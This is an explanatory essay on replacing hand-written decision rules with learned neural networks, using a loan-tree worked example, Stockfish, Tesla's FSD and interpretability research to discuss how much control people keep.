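# Replacing hand-written decision logic with learned structure, and what it does to control

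## Written rules and learned structure

Decision logic is the part of a computer program that determines what happens in each case, such as whether a bank grants a loan or which move a chess program plays. For most of the history of computing, programmers wrote this logic as explicit tests and branches. Many systems now learn the equivalent from examples. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network's outputs fit the examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. People can read a short list of tests, check it and change a line of it, but doing the same with several billion numbers is much harder. Engineers, regulators and safety researchers therefore disagree about whether learned logic can replace written logic, and how much control anyone keeps when it does.

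In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems, programs that gave specialist advice from a large stock of hand-written rules, by interviewing specialists at length. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, wrote that these interviews typically yielded a few rules per working day, while a task might need hundreds or thousands. He proposed letting a program work out the rules from past cases instead.

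### The loan tree

Suppose a lender decides on applications with three questions:

```
Has the applicant missed a payment in the past year?
   yes: Does the applicant have a guarantor?
           yes: refer to a loan officer
           no:  refuse
   no:  Would the repayment exceed a third of monthly income?
           yes: offer a smaller loan
           no:  approve
```

A logic tree is a set of explicit tests arranged in branches, each ending in a decision. Every route from the top to a decision is also a written rule, meaning a condition and an action that a person stated in code. For example, a loan program might refuse any applicant who has missed a payment and has no guarantor. The decision path is the series of steps that leads from one applicant's details to one outcome. An applicant refused under this rule has a path of two steps, and the size of the repayment does not affect the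 decision because the program never reaches the test for it.

### Learning the tree from records

A person wrote that tree, but a program could have found its three tests in the lender's files. Here are ten past borrowers, all fictional:

| Borrower | Missed a payment | Repayment over a third of income | Guarantor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes | repaid |
| 2 | no | no | yes | repaid |
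| 3 | no | no | no | repaid |
| 4 | no | no | no | repaid |
| 5 | no | no | no | repaid |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | defaulted |
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | repaid |
| 8 | yes | yes | no | defaulted |
| 9 | yes | no | no | defaulted |
| 10 | yes | no | no | defaulted |

Quinlan's program, ID3, builds a tree from the top down, so everything depends on which question goes first. ID3 makes the choice with a quantity from information theory, now usually called entropy. Roughly, it is the average number of yes-or-no answers that someone would still need in order to know a borrower's result. Entropy is 0 when everyone in a group had the same result and 1 bit when half repaid and half defaulted. For a group in which a share p repaid and a share q defaulted, the formula is

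entropy = −p log₂ p − q log₂ q

Six of the ten borrowers repaid and four defaulted, which gives 0.971 bits before any question.

Four borrowers answer yes to the question about missed payments, and one of them repaid (entropy 0.811). Six answer no, and five of them repaid (entropy 0.650). Weighting each group's entropy by its size gives 0.4 × 0.811 + 0.6 × 0.650 = 0.715 bits. The question's information gain is the reduction in uncertainty, 0.971 − 0.715 = 0.256 bits. The question about the size of the repayment puts three borrowers in one group, one of whom repaid (0.918), and seven in the other, five of whom repaid (0.863). The weighted average is 0.880, so the gain is only 0.091. The guarantor question has an even smaller gain, 0.046.

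ID3 therefore puts missed payments at the top and repeats the calculation inside each group. Among the four borrowers who had missed a payment, the guarantor question separates the one who repaid from the three who did not. Among the other six, the size of the repayment picks out the single defaulter. The program has arrived at the lender's three questions in the lender's order. (The table was easy to arrange that way. Real files are less obliging.)

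The ends of the branches differ, though, because a learned tree can end only in "repaid" or "defaulted", the only results in the records. "Offer a smaller loan" and "refer to a loan officer" are choices about what to do with a prediction, and a person still has to make them.

Learning also brings weaknesses that a human author might have avoided. The guarantor question ranked last at the top of the tree but was decisive one level down. ID3 takes the best question at each step without looking ahead, and Quinlan concedes that it may overlook better trees. The repayment question depends entirely on borrower 6, and the tree would not contain it if a clerk had entered that result as "repaid". Quinlan introduced one error of this kind into his own example, a table of fourteen Saturday mornings, and the smallest correct tree grew from eight nodes to twelve. He added a statistical test that blocks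 a question unless the data show with high confidence that it is relevant. Information gain also favours questions with many possible answers, so a column of account numbers would score perfectly even though it has no predictive value.

With such repairs, the method worked well enough for industry to adopt it. In one chess problem, ID3 built a tree from a fifth of 715 positions, and the tree classified over 84% of the rest correctly. A tree that classified all 715 correctly had about 150 nodes, which a person can read, though not quickly.

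### The same table in a neural network

A neural network can learn from the same ten rows. Code each answer as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and each result as 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves any other sum alone. (Units usually add a constant as well, which the arithmetic below leaves out.)

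Two units, A and B, are enough here. Their starting weights are arbitrary:

| Unit | Weight on missed payment | Weight on large repayment | Weight on guarantor | Weight on the unit's own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Borrower 8 had missed a payment, faced a large repayment and had no guarantor. Unit A's sum is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Unit B's is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, which ReLU turns into 0. The network's output is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3. Borrower 8 defaulted, so the right answer was 1. Training requires a single measure of the error, and we can use half the squared difference: ½ × (0.3 − 1)² = 0.245.

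Gradient descent lowers this error. It uses calculus to find the rate at which the error changes as each weight changes, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. For the weight on A's output, the rate is the miss times A's value, −0.7 × 0.6 = −0.42. For A's weights on missed payment and large repayment, it is −0.7 × 0.5 = −0.35. The rate is zero for the guarantor weight, because borrower 8 had no guarantor, and for every weight attached to B, because B contributed nothing. With a step size of 0.1, the three weights that move become 0.542, 0.535 and 0.135. The output for borrower 8 rises from 0.30 to 0.36, and the error falls to 0.203.

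The same step also affects borrower 7, who gave the same first two answers but had a guarantor and repaid. That output rises from 0.25 to 0.30, away from the correct value of 0, and a later step on row 7 would have to lower it. Training consists of many such steps over all the rows. Nothing in the procedure favours weights that a person could explain. A single weight also has no fixed meaning, because if all of A's incoming weights are doubled and the weight on its output is halved, the network behaves exactly as before.

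People still make decisions in this process, but at a different level. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), a study of networks that steer a tractor, the engineer chooses the architecture, the data or reward, and the measure of error, and an optimiser then tunes every weight. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

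### Who produced the logic, and what form it takes

Discussions of this change often confuse how the logic originated with the form it takes. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, describes as common the view that logic-based systems, whose statements people typically write by hand, are open to inspection, while machine learning mostly is not. The post quotes an exception from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who say that a learner based on decision trees is far easier to inspect than a complicated neural network. It then asks whether these categories reliably predict transparency at all.

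ID3's tree is logic from a training procedure in the form of symbols. The opposite combination exists too. Take the two-unit network, discard its weights and choose new ones by hand:

default = ReLU(missed payment − guarantor) + ReLU(large repayment − missed payment)

The first term equals 1 only for an applicant who has missed a payment and has no guarantor. The second equals 1 only for an applicant who has never missed a payment and has a large repayment. Their sum matches the learned tree's output for all eight possible applicants, and each of its weights is 1, −1 or 0.

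*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automated this kind of construction for transformers, the type of network used in current language models, which are trained to predict text. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, and the Tracr compiler turns the program into weights. One example program computes, at each position in a string, what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x. The compiler lays out the program's operations as a graph and works out which values each operation can produce. It then translates the operations one at a time. An operation on a single position becomes two weight matrices with a ReLU between them, ReLU(xW₁)W₂, where x is now the vector of numbers at that position. An operation that gathers information from several positions becomes an attention head, the component that moves information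 between positions. Finally, Tracr assigns the pieces to layers and reserves separate dimensions of the network's internal vector for each variable. The model for the example program has fourteen such dimensions, and its designers can name what each one holds.

The compiler's developers built it as a test bed where researchers can try a method for explaining networks on one whose workings are already known. They do not expect anyone to compile a full language model this way.

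With that, all four combinations have an example:

| | Symbols | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| A person designed it | The lender's own tree | The two-unit network with hand-chosen weights; the compiled transformers of Lindner and colleagues |
| Training produced it | The tree that ID3 grows from the ten records | The two-unit network after gradient descent; today's language models |

Lindner and colleagues found that a little training can be enough to make a designed model depart from its design. They froze a compiled model's weights and trained one extra matrix to squeeze its internal vector into fewer dimensions. The model for the letter x performed essentially as well with six dimensions as with fourteen. A model that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers no longer produced the outputs the design called for. Their average similarity to the original outputs was about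 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The designers had given every position its own slot, but the squeezed model seems to have stored each number's target position as a single quantity, so the designers' labels no longer described it accurately.

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, could write out the weights of a small working network in one reply, with no training and no tools. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the work in a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra's network for the video game Breakout had 20,486 weights, of which only 815 were nonzero, whereas nearly all the weights in a network trained on the game are nonzero. Two language models, working separately and without running the network, translated Astra's weights into Python programs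 that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They also reported that the network ignores the bricks.

So logic stored as weights can still be readable. The approach reached its limit on handwritten digits, where the networks Astra produced were right about 50% of the time. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit scores 82%, and ordinary training scores about 97%. The sprint was short and nobody has independently reviewed its code, but the gap is wide. A plausible explanation is that nobody has a short set of rules for telling a 9 from a 4, as they do for playing Breakout.

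*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using twenty unpublished games. When language models could design their own networks, 93% of the parameters were exactly zero, and Lehmann calls the results "programs in network form". Ordinary Python from the same models did better. In a network of fixed design, the best written weights solved 56% of episodes on new levels, while Python from the four strongest models solved 97–100%. Lehmann points out that a written network comes with no proof of correctness, so he had to measure correctness by play. Further training did not help, because the first update wiped out most of a written network's success.

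Some systems don't fit neatly into any cell of the table. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had a language model read labelled tabular data, much like the lender's, and write a network's weights from it without running the network. The weights were therefore based on data but not set by a training procedure. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes a compiler that builds one trained network into the layers of another, and cites earlier work on transformers trained under constraints so that they can later be converted into readable programs. The table still helps with ordinary cases. Calling a system a neural network describes its form, but how much anyone knows about how it works depends heavily on where its weights came from.

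### Interpretability, audit, guarantee and controllability

"Control" over a decision system covers several properties, and even the loan tree can have some of them without the others.

Interpretability is how far a person can understand how a system computes its outputs. The loan tree is about as interpretable as a system can be. In an audit, someone other than the builder examines how a system decides and whether it meets a standard. If the lender treats the tree as a trade secret, an examiner who sees only refusal letters cannot audit it, however clear the tree is to the lender's own staff. Even if the lender published the tree, nobody could establish which path led to a disputed refusal without a record of the applicant's answers.

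A guarantee is a proof that a system meets a specification, an exact statement of what it must or must not do, for every input in a stated range, while a test covers only the inputs that someone tried. Software guarantees usually come from formal verification, which MIRI describes as a mathematical proof that a system performs correctly with respect to a formal specification. The loan tree takes three yes-or-no answers, so there are eight possible applicants. Anyone could run all eight and prove that no applicant with a clean record is refused, without looking inside the tree. The same check works on the trained two-unit network, even though nobody can interpret its weights. Reading the tree cannot prove that approved applicants will repay, because that depends on the people and their finances. A proof also covers only what the specification mentions, so a bankrupt guarantor still counts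 as a "yes".

Controllability is the ability to state a wanted behaviour, bring it about, confirm it and leave other behaviour unchanged. Leaving other behaviour unchanged is called locality. If the lender replaces "refer to a loan officer" with "refuse", the change affects only applicants who have a missed payment and a guarantor. Lengthening the period in the top question from one year to two is less local. Someone who missed a payment eighteen months ago, has no guarantor and wants a small loan goes from approval to refusal, although nobody edited either of those lines. Edits to hand-written logic are not always local, but a reader can at least trace what an edit will affect. The training step for borrower 8 brought about a wanted change without anyone understanding the weights, but it also moved borrower 7 in the wrong direction.

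## What it means to replace a hand-built tree

When an engineer says that a network has replaced a set of written rules, they may mean that it gives the same output as the rules on every possible input. More often they mean that it does the job as well or better. A customer or regulator may also take this to mean that people can still do whatever they did with the rules, such as tracing a refusal to its cause or changing a single line. Identical output rules out better performance, because a network that reproduces the loan tree exactly also reproduces its bad loans. A network that performs better has to disagree with the tree on some inputs.

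### Turning the loan tree into a network

Exact reproduction is easy for a tree as small as the lender's. It takes threshold units, which compute a weighted sum as ReLU units do, but output 1 if the sum exceeds a set threshold and 0 if it does not. The first layer has one unit for each question in the tree:

| Unit | Input (weight 1) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| M | Missed payments in the past year | 0 |
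| G | Number of guarantors | 0 |
| R | Repayment divided by monthly income | 1/3 |

The second layer has one unit for each ending. Its weights and threshold allow it to output 1 only when the answers match that branch:

| Unit | Weighted sum | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to a loan officer | M + G | 1.5 |
| Refuse | M − G | 0.5 |
| Offer a smaller loan | R − M | 0.5 |
| Approve | −M − R | −0.5 |

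Suppose an applicant earns 3,000 a month, would repay 1,200 a month, missed one payment last year and has no guarantor. M is 1 because of the missed payment, G is 0 because there is no guarantor, and R is 1 because the repayment is 0.4 of income, which is more than a third. The sum for "refuse" is 1 − 0 = 1, which is above 0.5, so that unit outputs 1. The other three sums are 1, 0 and −2, all below their thresholds, so those units output 0. A third layer multiplies each of the four outputs by the code number for its decision and adds the products. Since exactly one output is 1, the total is the code for the right decision.

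The same recipe works for any tree. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) shows that a tree with h levels of yes-or-no questions needs at most 2^h − 1 units in the network's first layer. It also proves the converse, that every three-layer network with the same restrictions on its weights is a decision tree. The paper traces the name for such networks, "EntropyNet", to Sethi in 1990.

The network and the tree still work differently inside. For our applicant, the tree never checks the size of the repayment, whereas the network computes R for everyone and gives it a weight of zero in the "refuse" unit. People usually convert a tree so that training can improve it. *Multiple Instance Learning with Trainable Decision Tree Ensembles* (2023) converts a tree with three questions and four endings, the same shape as the lender's. In the first layer, it freezes the weights that choose which input each question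 concerns and trains only the cut-offs. Doing the same with the lender's tree would let training on the records change "a third of monthly income" to some other fraction. Each question would still concern the same input, but the network's outputs would no longer be identical to the tree's.

### Turning a network into a tree

A ReLU unit is either on, when it passes its sum along, or off, when it outputs zero. For anyone who knows which units are on, the rest of the calculation is plain weighted addition. Each on/off pattern can therefore serve as one branch of a tree, with a formula at the end in place of a fixed decision. After the training step on borrower 8, the two-unit network from the loan example becomes this:

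```
Is 0.535 × missed + 0.135 × large − 0.2 × guarantor above 0?   (unit A)
   yes: Is −0.6 × missed + 0.4 × large + 0.3 × guarantor above 0?   (unit B)
           yes: output −0.010 × missed + 0.273 × large + 0.042 × guarantor
           no:  output 0.290 × missed + 0.073 × large − 0.108 × guarantor
   no:  Is −0.6 × missed + 0.4 × large + 0.3 × guarantor above 0?   (unit B)
           yes: output −0.300 × missed + 0.200 × large + 0.150 × guarantor
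           no:  output 0
```

For borrower 8, who had a missed payment and a large repayment but no guarantor, the answers are yes and then no. The formula gives 0.290 + 0.073 = 0.363, matching the network's output. In a deeper network, the sum that reaches a later unit depends on which earlier units are on, so the questions further down the tree have different weights on different branches.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such a tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network (one in which information passes only from input to output), so these networks are literally decision trees. The paper presents its theorem as a formal proof of something Aytekin observed in 2022.

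This fact is hard to use, partly because of size. Each of n units can be on or off, which allows up to 2^n patterns, or about 10^30 for a hundred units. Some patterns may never occur. With three numerical inputs, a single layer of a hundred units can divide the possible inputs into at most 166,751 regions. But a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, which raises the maximum for a hundred units to the full 2^100. Rewriting the network in threshold units doesn't avoid the problem, because the construction in *Expressiveness of Rectifier Networks* (2015) turns one hidden layer of n₁ + n₂ ReLU units into a layer of 2^(n₁ + n₂) threshold units. Converting a tree to a network takes far fewer units, about one per question and one per ending.

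The questions are a problem even in a small tree. The tree above has only four endings, but one of its questions is whether 0.535 times a missed payment plus 0.135 times a large repayment exceeds 0.2 times a guarantor, which no loan officer would ask. Writing the network as a tree puts its weights into the questions without explaining them.

Equivalence is also too easy to get. Any system with a finite number of possible inputs has an equivalent tree, because someone could in principle list every input with its output. The list has eight rows for the loan decision, but for photographs it would be too long to store, and a reader would learn nothing from it about the next photograph. The theorem is useful in proofs, where it breaks a network into a finite set of linear cases. To make networks readable, researchers have mostly settled for smaller trees that only approximate them. Even these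 have problems. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020), a survey that traces such attempts back to 1999, reports that faithful trees grow quite large and that the approach extends poorly to images, audio and language.

### Better performance: Stockfish

Most people who replace rules with a network want better outputs than the rules gave, and chess offers an unusually clean case. Stockfish, a free chess program, chooses moves by searching ahead through moves and replies. It uses alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that cannot change the final choice. At the end of each line, it scores how good the position is. For years it did this with the classical evaluation, a function of chess concepts that experts had written by hand.

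Stockfish's developers announced that on 6 August 2020 the project had added a neural network that could score positions in place of the hand-written evaluation. Its inputs are basic facts about the position. The developers trained it on evaluations of millions of positions searched to moderate depth, so it learned to estimate at once what the program would otherwise have had to find by looking ahead. Both evaluations fed the same search.

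Chess programmers measure strength in Elo points, and a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, an article from the Chess Programming Wiki, the network had added around 100 points by August 2020. A patch that month gained another 20 by using the network for positions where material was fairly balanced and the hand-written code for the rest, and for a time this combination was the best arrangement.

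In July 2023 the Stockfish developers removed the classical evaluation altogether. According to their explanation, reproduced in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, the hand-written code was probably the best of its kind but had become unimportant for playing strength. It made up roughly a quarter of the program and still needed maintenance. They had hoped to get ideas from it for new network inputs or search improvements, but this never happened. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), a blog post listing that build, has "Elo −2,35" in its title. If that figure measures the removal, the change lowered the expected score by about a third of a percentage point.

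Stockfish 16.1 was the first official release without the hand-written evaluation, and Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 27 points over the previous release. That gain doesn't measure the effect of deleting the rules alone, because the release also had a new network design. It also added a second network to evaluate easily decided positions quickly, a job similar to the last one the hand-written code had done.

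Here the network replaced written logic because it performed better, which the developers could test reliably by playing one version against the other. But they replaced only the part that judged positions. The search, which determines which positions to examine and how to choose among the results, was still hand-written.

### Better performance: Tesla's version 12

Tesla made a larger claim in a setting where measurement is much harder. Its Full Self-Driving software, or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver remains responsible for the car. CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Version 12* (2024) reported that version 12 started reaching customers in January 2024. Tesla said in release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, that a single network trained on millions of video clips now handled city driving, "replacing over 300k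 lines of explicit C++ code."

The line count comes from Tesla and covered only city streets. According to Fortune (2025), highway driving stayed on hand-written heuristics until the end of September 2024, so comparisons of "version 12" with later software can mix two kinds of logic. Fortune cited city-driving data from a tracking site that showed 40 miles between critical interventions by the driver, up from 21 with the 12.5 versions. That is a real improvement if the data are sound, but a network controlled the car in both cases, so the figures don't show how the network compared with the C++.

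Tesla's broader safety claims have not held up well. The company has said FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Reuters examined the method and asked eleven traffic-safety researchers to review it for *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*. Tesla had counted its own crashes only when an airbag deployed, but compared them with a federal rate that includes much milder crashes. It had also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older. Ten of the eleven researchers called the result misleading marketing. In November 2026 Tesla began releasing version 15. The announcement, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), promises "25x better handling of safety critical cases", but the release notes do not explain how Tesla arrived at that figure.

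The best independent evidence comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. In October 2024 it began investigating whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust has degraded its cameras and warns the driver in time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes identified by March 2026, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's own analysis found that an updated detection system might have affected three of the nine. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the case covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

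A second investigation, which began in October 2025, is more relevant to the question of written rules. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, but no deaths. The most common reports are of cars that drove through red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. At least some seem to have stopped completely at the light and then driven on while it was still red. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that the agency was looking at 62 complaints by December.

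These files can't show whether replacing code with a network made FSD safer or more dangerous. Both investigations cover all versions of FSD, and the one fatal crash in the visibility case happened on 28 November 2023, before version 12 reached customers. Crash counts also need to be compared with miles driven. In a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for the software version in each crash and for monthly mileage in each driving mode. The requested mileage starts in July 2024, about six months after version 12 appeared, so it would not provide a crash rate for the old city code. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

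Individual crashes are harder still to interpret, because a person is always supposed to be supervising. In one fatal crash, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden the software (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). In October 2026, a car hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but they had not independently confirmed this (Digital Trends, 2026, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*). In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*) described three more deadly crashes from partly redacted federal records. It may be unclear even whether FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, was running.

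There is solid evidence that FSD still makes serious mistakes, including mistakes about simple traffic rules. There is no good public evidence on whether the network makes more or fewer of them than the 300,000 lines of hand-written code did. The network may well perform better, but Tesla has not shown this as Stockfish's developers did for their network.

### Why experts cannot write it all down

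People expected a network to beat code that skilled programmers had spent years refining partly because interviewing experts was slow, as Quinlan described. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, called this difficulty a bottleneck, and it became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Computers could run far more rules than anyone could extract from the experts.

Interviewing experts was slow, and with practice people also stop noticing the steps they take. A driver approaching a crossing can often tell that a pedestrian is about to step out, but would struggle to list the cues or say how much each one counts. An expert asked for a rule tends to give a textbook one, then overrule it when shown an odd case. Each exception becomes another rule that interacts with the old ones. Chess players can say that an exposed king is a weakness, but few could say what fraction of a pawn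 that weakness is worth once the queens are off the board, and an evaluation function needs that number. Stockfish's developers had already stopped relying entirely on experts, since they tuned the hand-written evaluation by playing test games.

Learning gets round the bottleneck because people only have to recognise a good decision, which is much easier than defining one. Tesla's procedure still uses a great deal of human judgement. Reuters describes hundreds of workers in a Utah office who watch clips from customers' cars and mark good and bad driving. Their knowledge reaches the software as labels on examples, and nobody has to turn it into rules. (Some people kept trying to write knowledge down anyway, most famously in the Cyc project, which went on for decades.)

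The bottleneck shows that interviewing experts is a poor way to get rules, but not that a neural network is needed, because a short, readable set of rules may still exist. ID3, for example, learned its chess tree from data without interviewing experts. Whether a readable model can perform as well as a network has to be tested on each task.

### When the written rule is the right answer

In chess and lending, there is a standard of success outside the rules. A move helps to win or it doesn't, and a borrower repays or defaults, so a learned system can turn out to be better than the experts. Income tax is different because the law defines the correct answer. Suppose that a country charges nothing on the first 10,000 of income, 20% on income from there to 50,000 and 40% on anything above. A network can represent this schedule exactly if someone sets its weights by hand:

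tax = 0.2 × ReLU(income − 10,000) + 0.2 × ReLU(income − 50,000)

Now suppose that nobody gives the network the schedule and it has to learn from five correct tax bills:

| Income | Tax |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 40,000 | 6,000 |
| 60,000 | 12,000 |
| 80,000 | 20,000 |

One function that fits all five points with zero training error joins each point to the next with a straight line, and a small ReLU network can compute it. For someone earning 50,000, it gives a tax of 9,000, halfway between 6,000 and 12,000, but the correct tax is 8,000. For someone earning 10,000, it gives 667, although that person owes nothing.

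More records would shrink these errors, and a learner that assumed the schedule consisted of a few flat rates could remove one of them. It could extend the line through the second and third points and the line through the last two, which would meet at exactly 50,000. But a person who supplies that assumption has already specified much of the schedule, and could more easily have supplied the rest. If the legislature moves the threshold to 55,000, a programmer changes one number, while the learner has only records from earlier years, which reflect the old threshold.

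A learned system can at best match a schedule like this. It might usefully supply the facts the schedule needs, such as the income on a scanned form, which nobody has adequate rules for reading.

Rules can settle some driving problems, while others depend on perception. The law determines whether a car may enter a junction on red, much as it determines the tax on 50,000. No comparable rule determines which patch of pixels is a red light in low sun, so a written rule about red lights or stop signs still depends on another component, usually a network, to detect them. If a car runs a red light because it misread the colour, it has a perception problem that C++ would probably not have solved. A car that correctly detects the red light, stops and then drives on while the light is still red has broken a rule that a programmer could have written in one line. NHTSA's file does not establish how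 many of its cases were of this second type.

### Tracing and editing after the switch

The lender's threshold network keeps nearly everything people valued in the tree. Each unit has a name, so a clerk who sees that M was 1 and G was 0 can tell why an application was refused. Changing the income limit from a third to a quarter means changing one threshold. The network keeps these conveniences because its builder put each question in its own unit, which training does not guarantee.

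*Editable XAI* (2026) describes a system in which a user writes a decision tree and the software converts it exactly into a network with a matching structure. To turn the network back into a tree the user can read, the system uses distillation, which fits a simple model to imitate the network's behaviour. This step is only approximate, so a user who edits the resulting tree may be editing something slightly different from what the network computes.

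Developers could take Stockfish's classical evaluation apart and see what each chess concept had contributed to a score. They can't get such a breakdown from the network that replaced it. But they no longer have to maintain a quarter of their code, whose rules had become a burden to edit. Users mostly want strong moves, so few of them had reason to object.

People have more reason to care how a car reached a decision. In the red-light investigation, NHTSA noted that several incidents had happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and that Tesla had since taken action there, but the file does not describe the fix. With the old hand-written code, engineers could at least have searched for the lines that dealt with traffic lights. Former employees told Reuters that before public demonstrations, staff worked long hours mapping routes and training the software on particular hazards, and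 that nobody could do this on a broad scale. NHTSA has also asked Tesla to define "regressions", a word that appears often in the company's internal performance documents. Programmers normally use it for something that stopped working after a change.

Version 15 adds a live, network-generated picture of the car's plan. Drivers may find it useful, but it doesn't show the reasons for the plan. The same release notes also include an older kind of instruction. If the driver twice cancels the slowdown at a speed camera, the car saves the location and stops slowing down there. A driver can read that instruction, predict what the car should do at the next camera and check whether it does.

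## What a readable model costs in accuracy

How much accuracy people give up for a readable model depends on what they count as readable. Four thousand instructions about speed cameras would be much harder to check than one. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers often call models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguished three meanings. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if someone could explain what each input, number and calculation means. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training method, for instance well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

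The lender's tree has four endings, or leaves, and easily passes the first two tests. Suppose that ID3 grows a tree with 4,000 leaves from a much larger file. Nobody could hold its 3,999 questions in mind at once, but if the tree is evenly balanced, each applicant faces at most 12 of them, so a clerk can still work out any single decision by hand. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may come in two types, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for one prediction. The large tree is also decomposable, at least formally, because every question still concerns something like income, but it is less clear what anyone would learn from "is income above 31,482?" nine levels down a branch. Size makes no difference to algorithmic transparency, since ID3 picks its questions in the same way for both trees.

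Lipton concludes that no type of model is readable by nature, and that a deep enough tree may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Even a part with an obvious meaning can mislead. In a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, the weight on vaccination may raise or lower the predicted risk of flu, depending on whether the inputs also include old age and weak immune systems.

### The supposed trade-off

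The statistician Leo Breiman helped invent CART, a tree-learning method from 1984, and later developed the random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. In 2001 he wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", and he gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. One argument for his view is that a large class of models usually contains the simple ones as special cases, so its best member can't be worse than the best simple model. But that member is hard to find from limited data, because a flexible model can also fit chance patterns.

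Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that a model must lose accuracy to be readable. She was mainly talking about structured data, or tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or number of late payments. On such data, she wrote, deep networks and other complex models often do no better than short rule lists or logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. She criticised a well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that showed accuracy falling as explainability rose, because it had no data behind it and no units on its axes.

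Some of her evidence comes from her own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. The algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest to build a black box and then explain it. A readable model did as well as the black boxes and won a prize. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) adds the case of Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at FICO and whose readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Rudin advocates readable models and chose these examples, but they are enough to show that a readable model isn't always less accurate.

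Rudin and Breiman also mean different things by a simple model. Breiman seems to have had linear models and CART trees in mind. CART, like ID3, can miss a better tree of the same size, so its results don't show how accurate trees can be. Rudin prefers to search for the model that minimises

share of training cases wrong + λ × size of the model

where λ (lambda) is the price of one extra leaf or rule. For the lender's ten borrowers, the calculation is short enough to do in full:

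| Leaves | Fewest possible errors | Total at λ = 0.05 | Total at λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The four-leaf tree is best under the lower size penalty. Under the higher one, the best tree uses only missed payments and misclassifies two borrowers.

### Three rules against COMPAS

Ten borrowers are easy, but on real data the number of possible models is enormous. CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, solves the problem for lists of if-then rules. It uses mathematical bounds to discard huge groups of lists without examining each one, and finishes with a proof that no other list has a lower total. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, it took less than a minute to produce this list, which predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

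```
If aged 18–20 and male: predict arrest
Otherwise, if aged 21–23 with 2–3 prior offences: predict arrest
Otherwise, if more than three prior offences: predict arrest
Otherwise: predict no arrest
```

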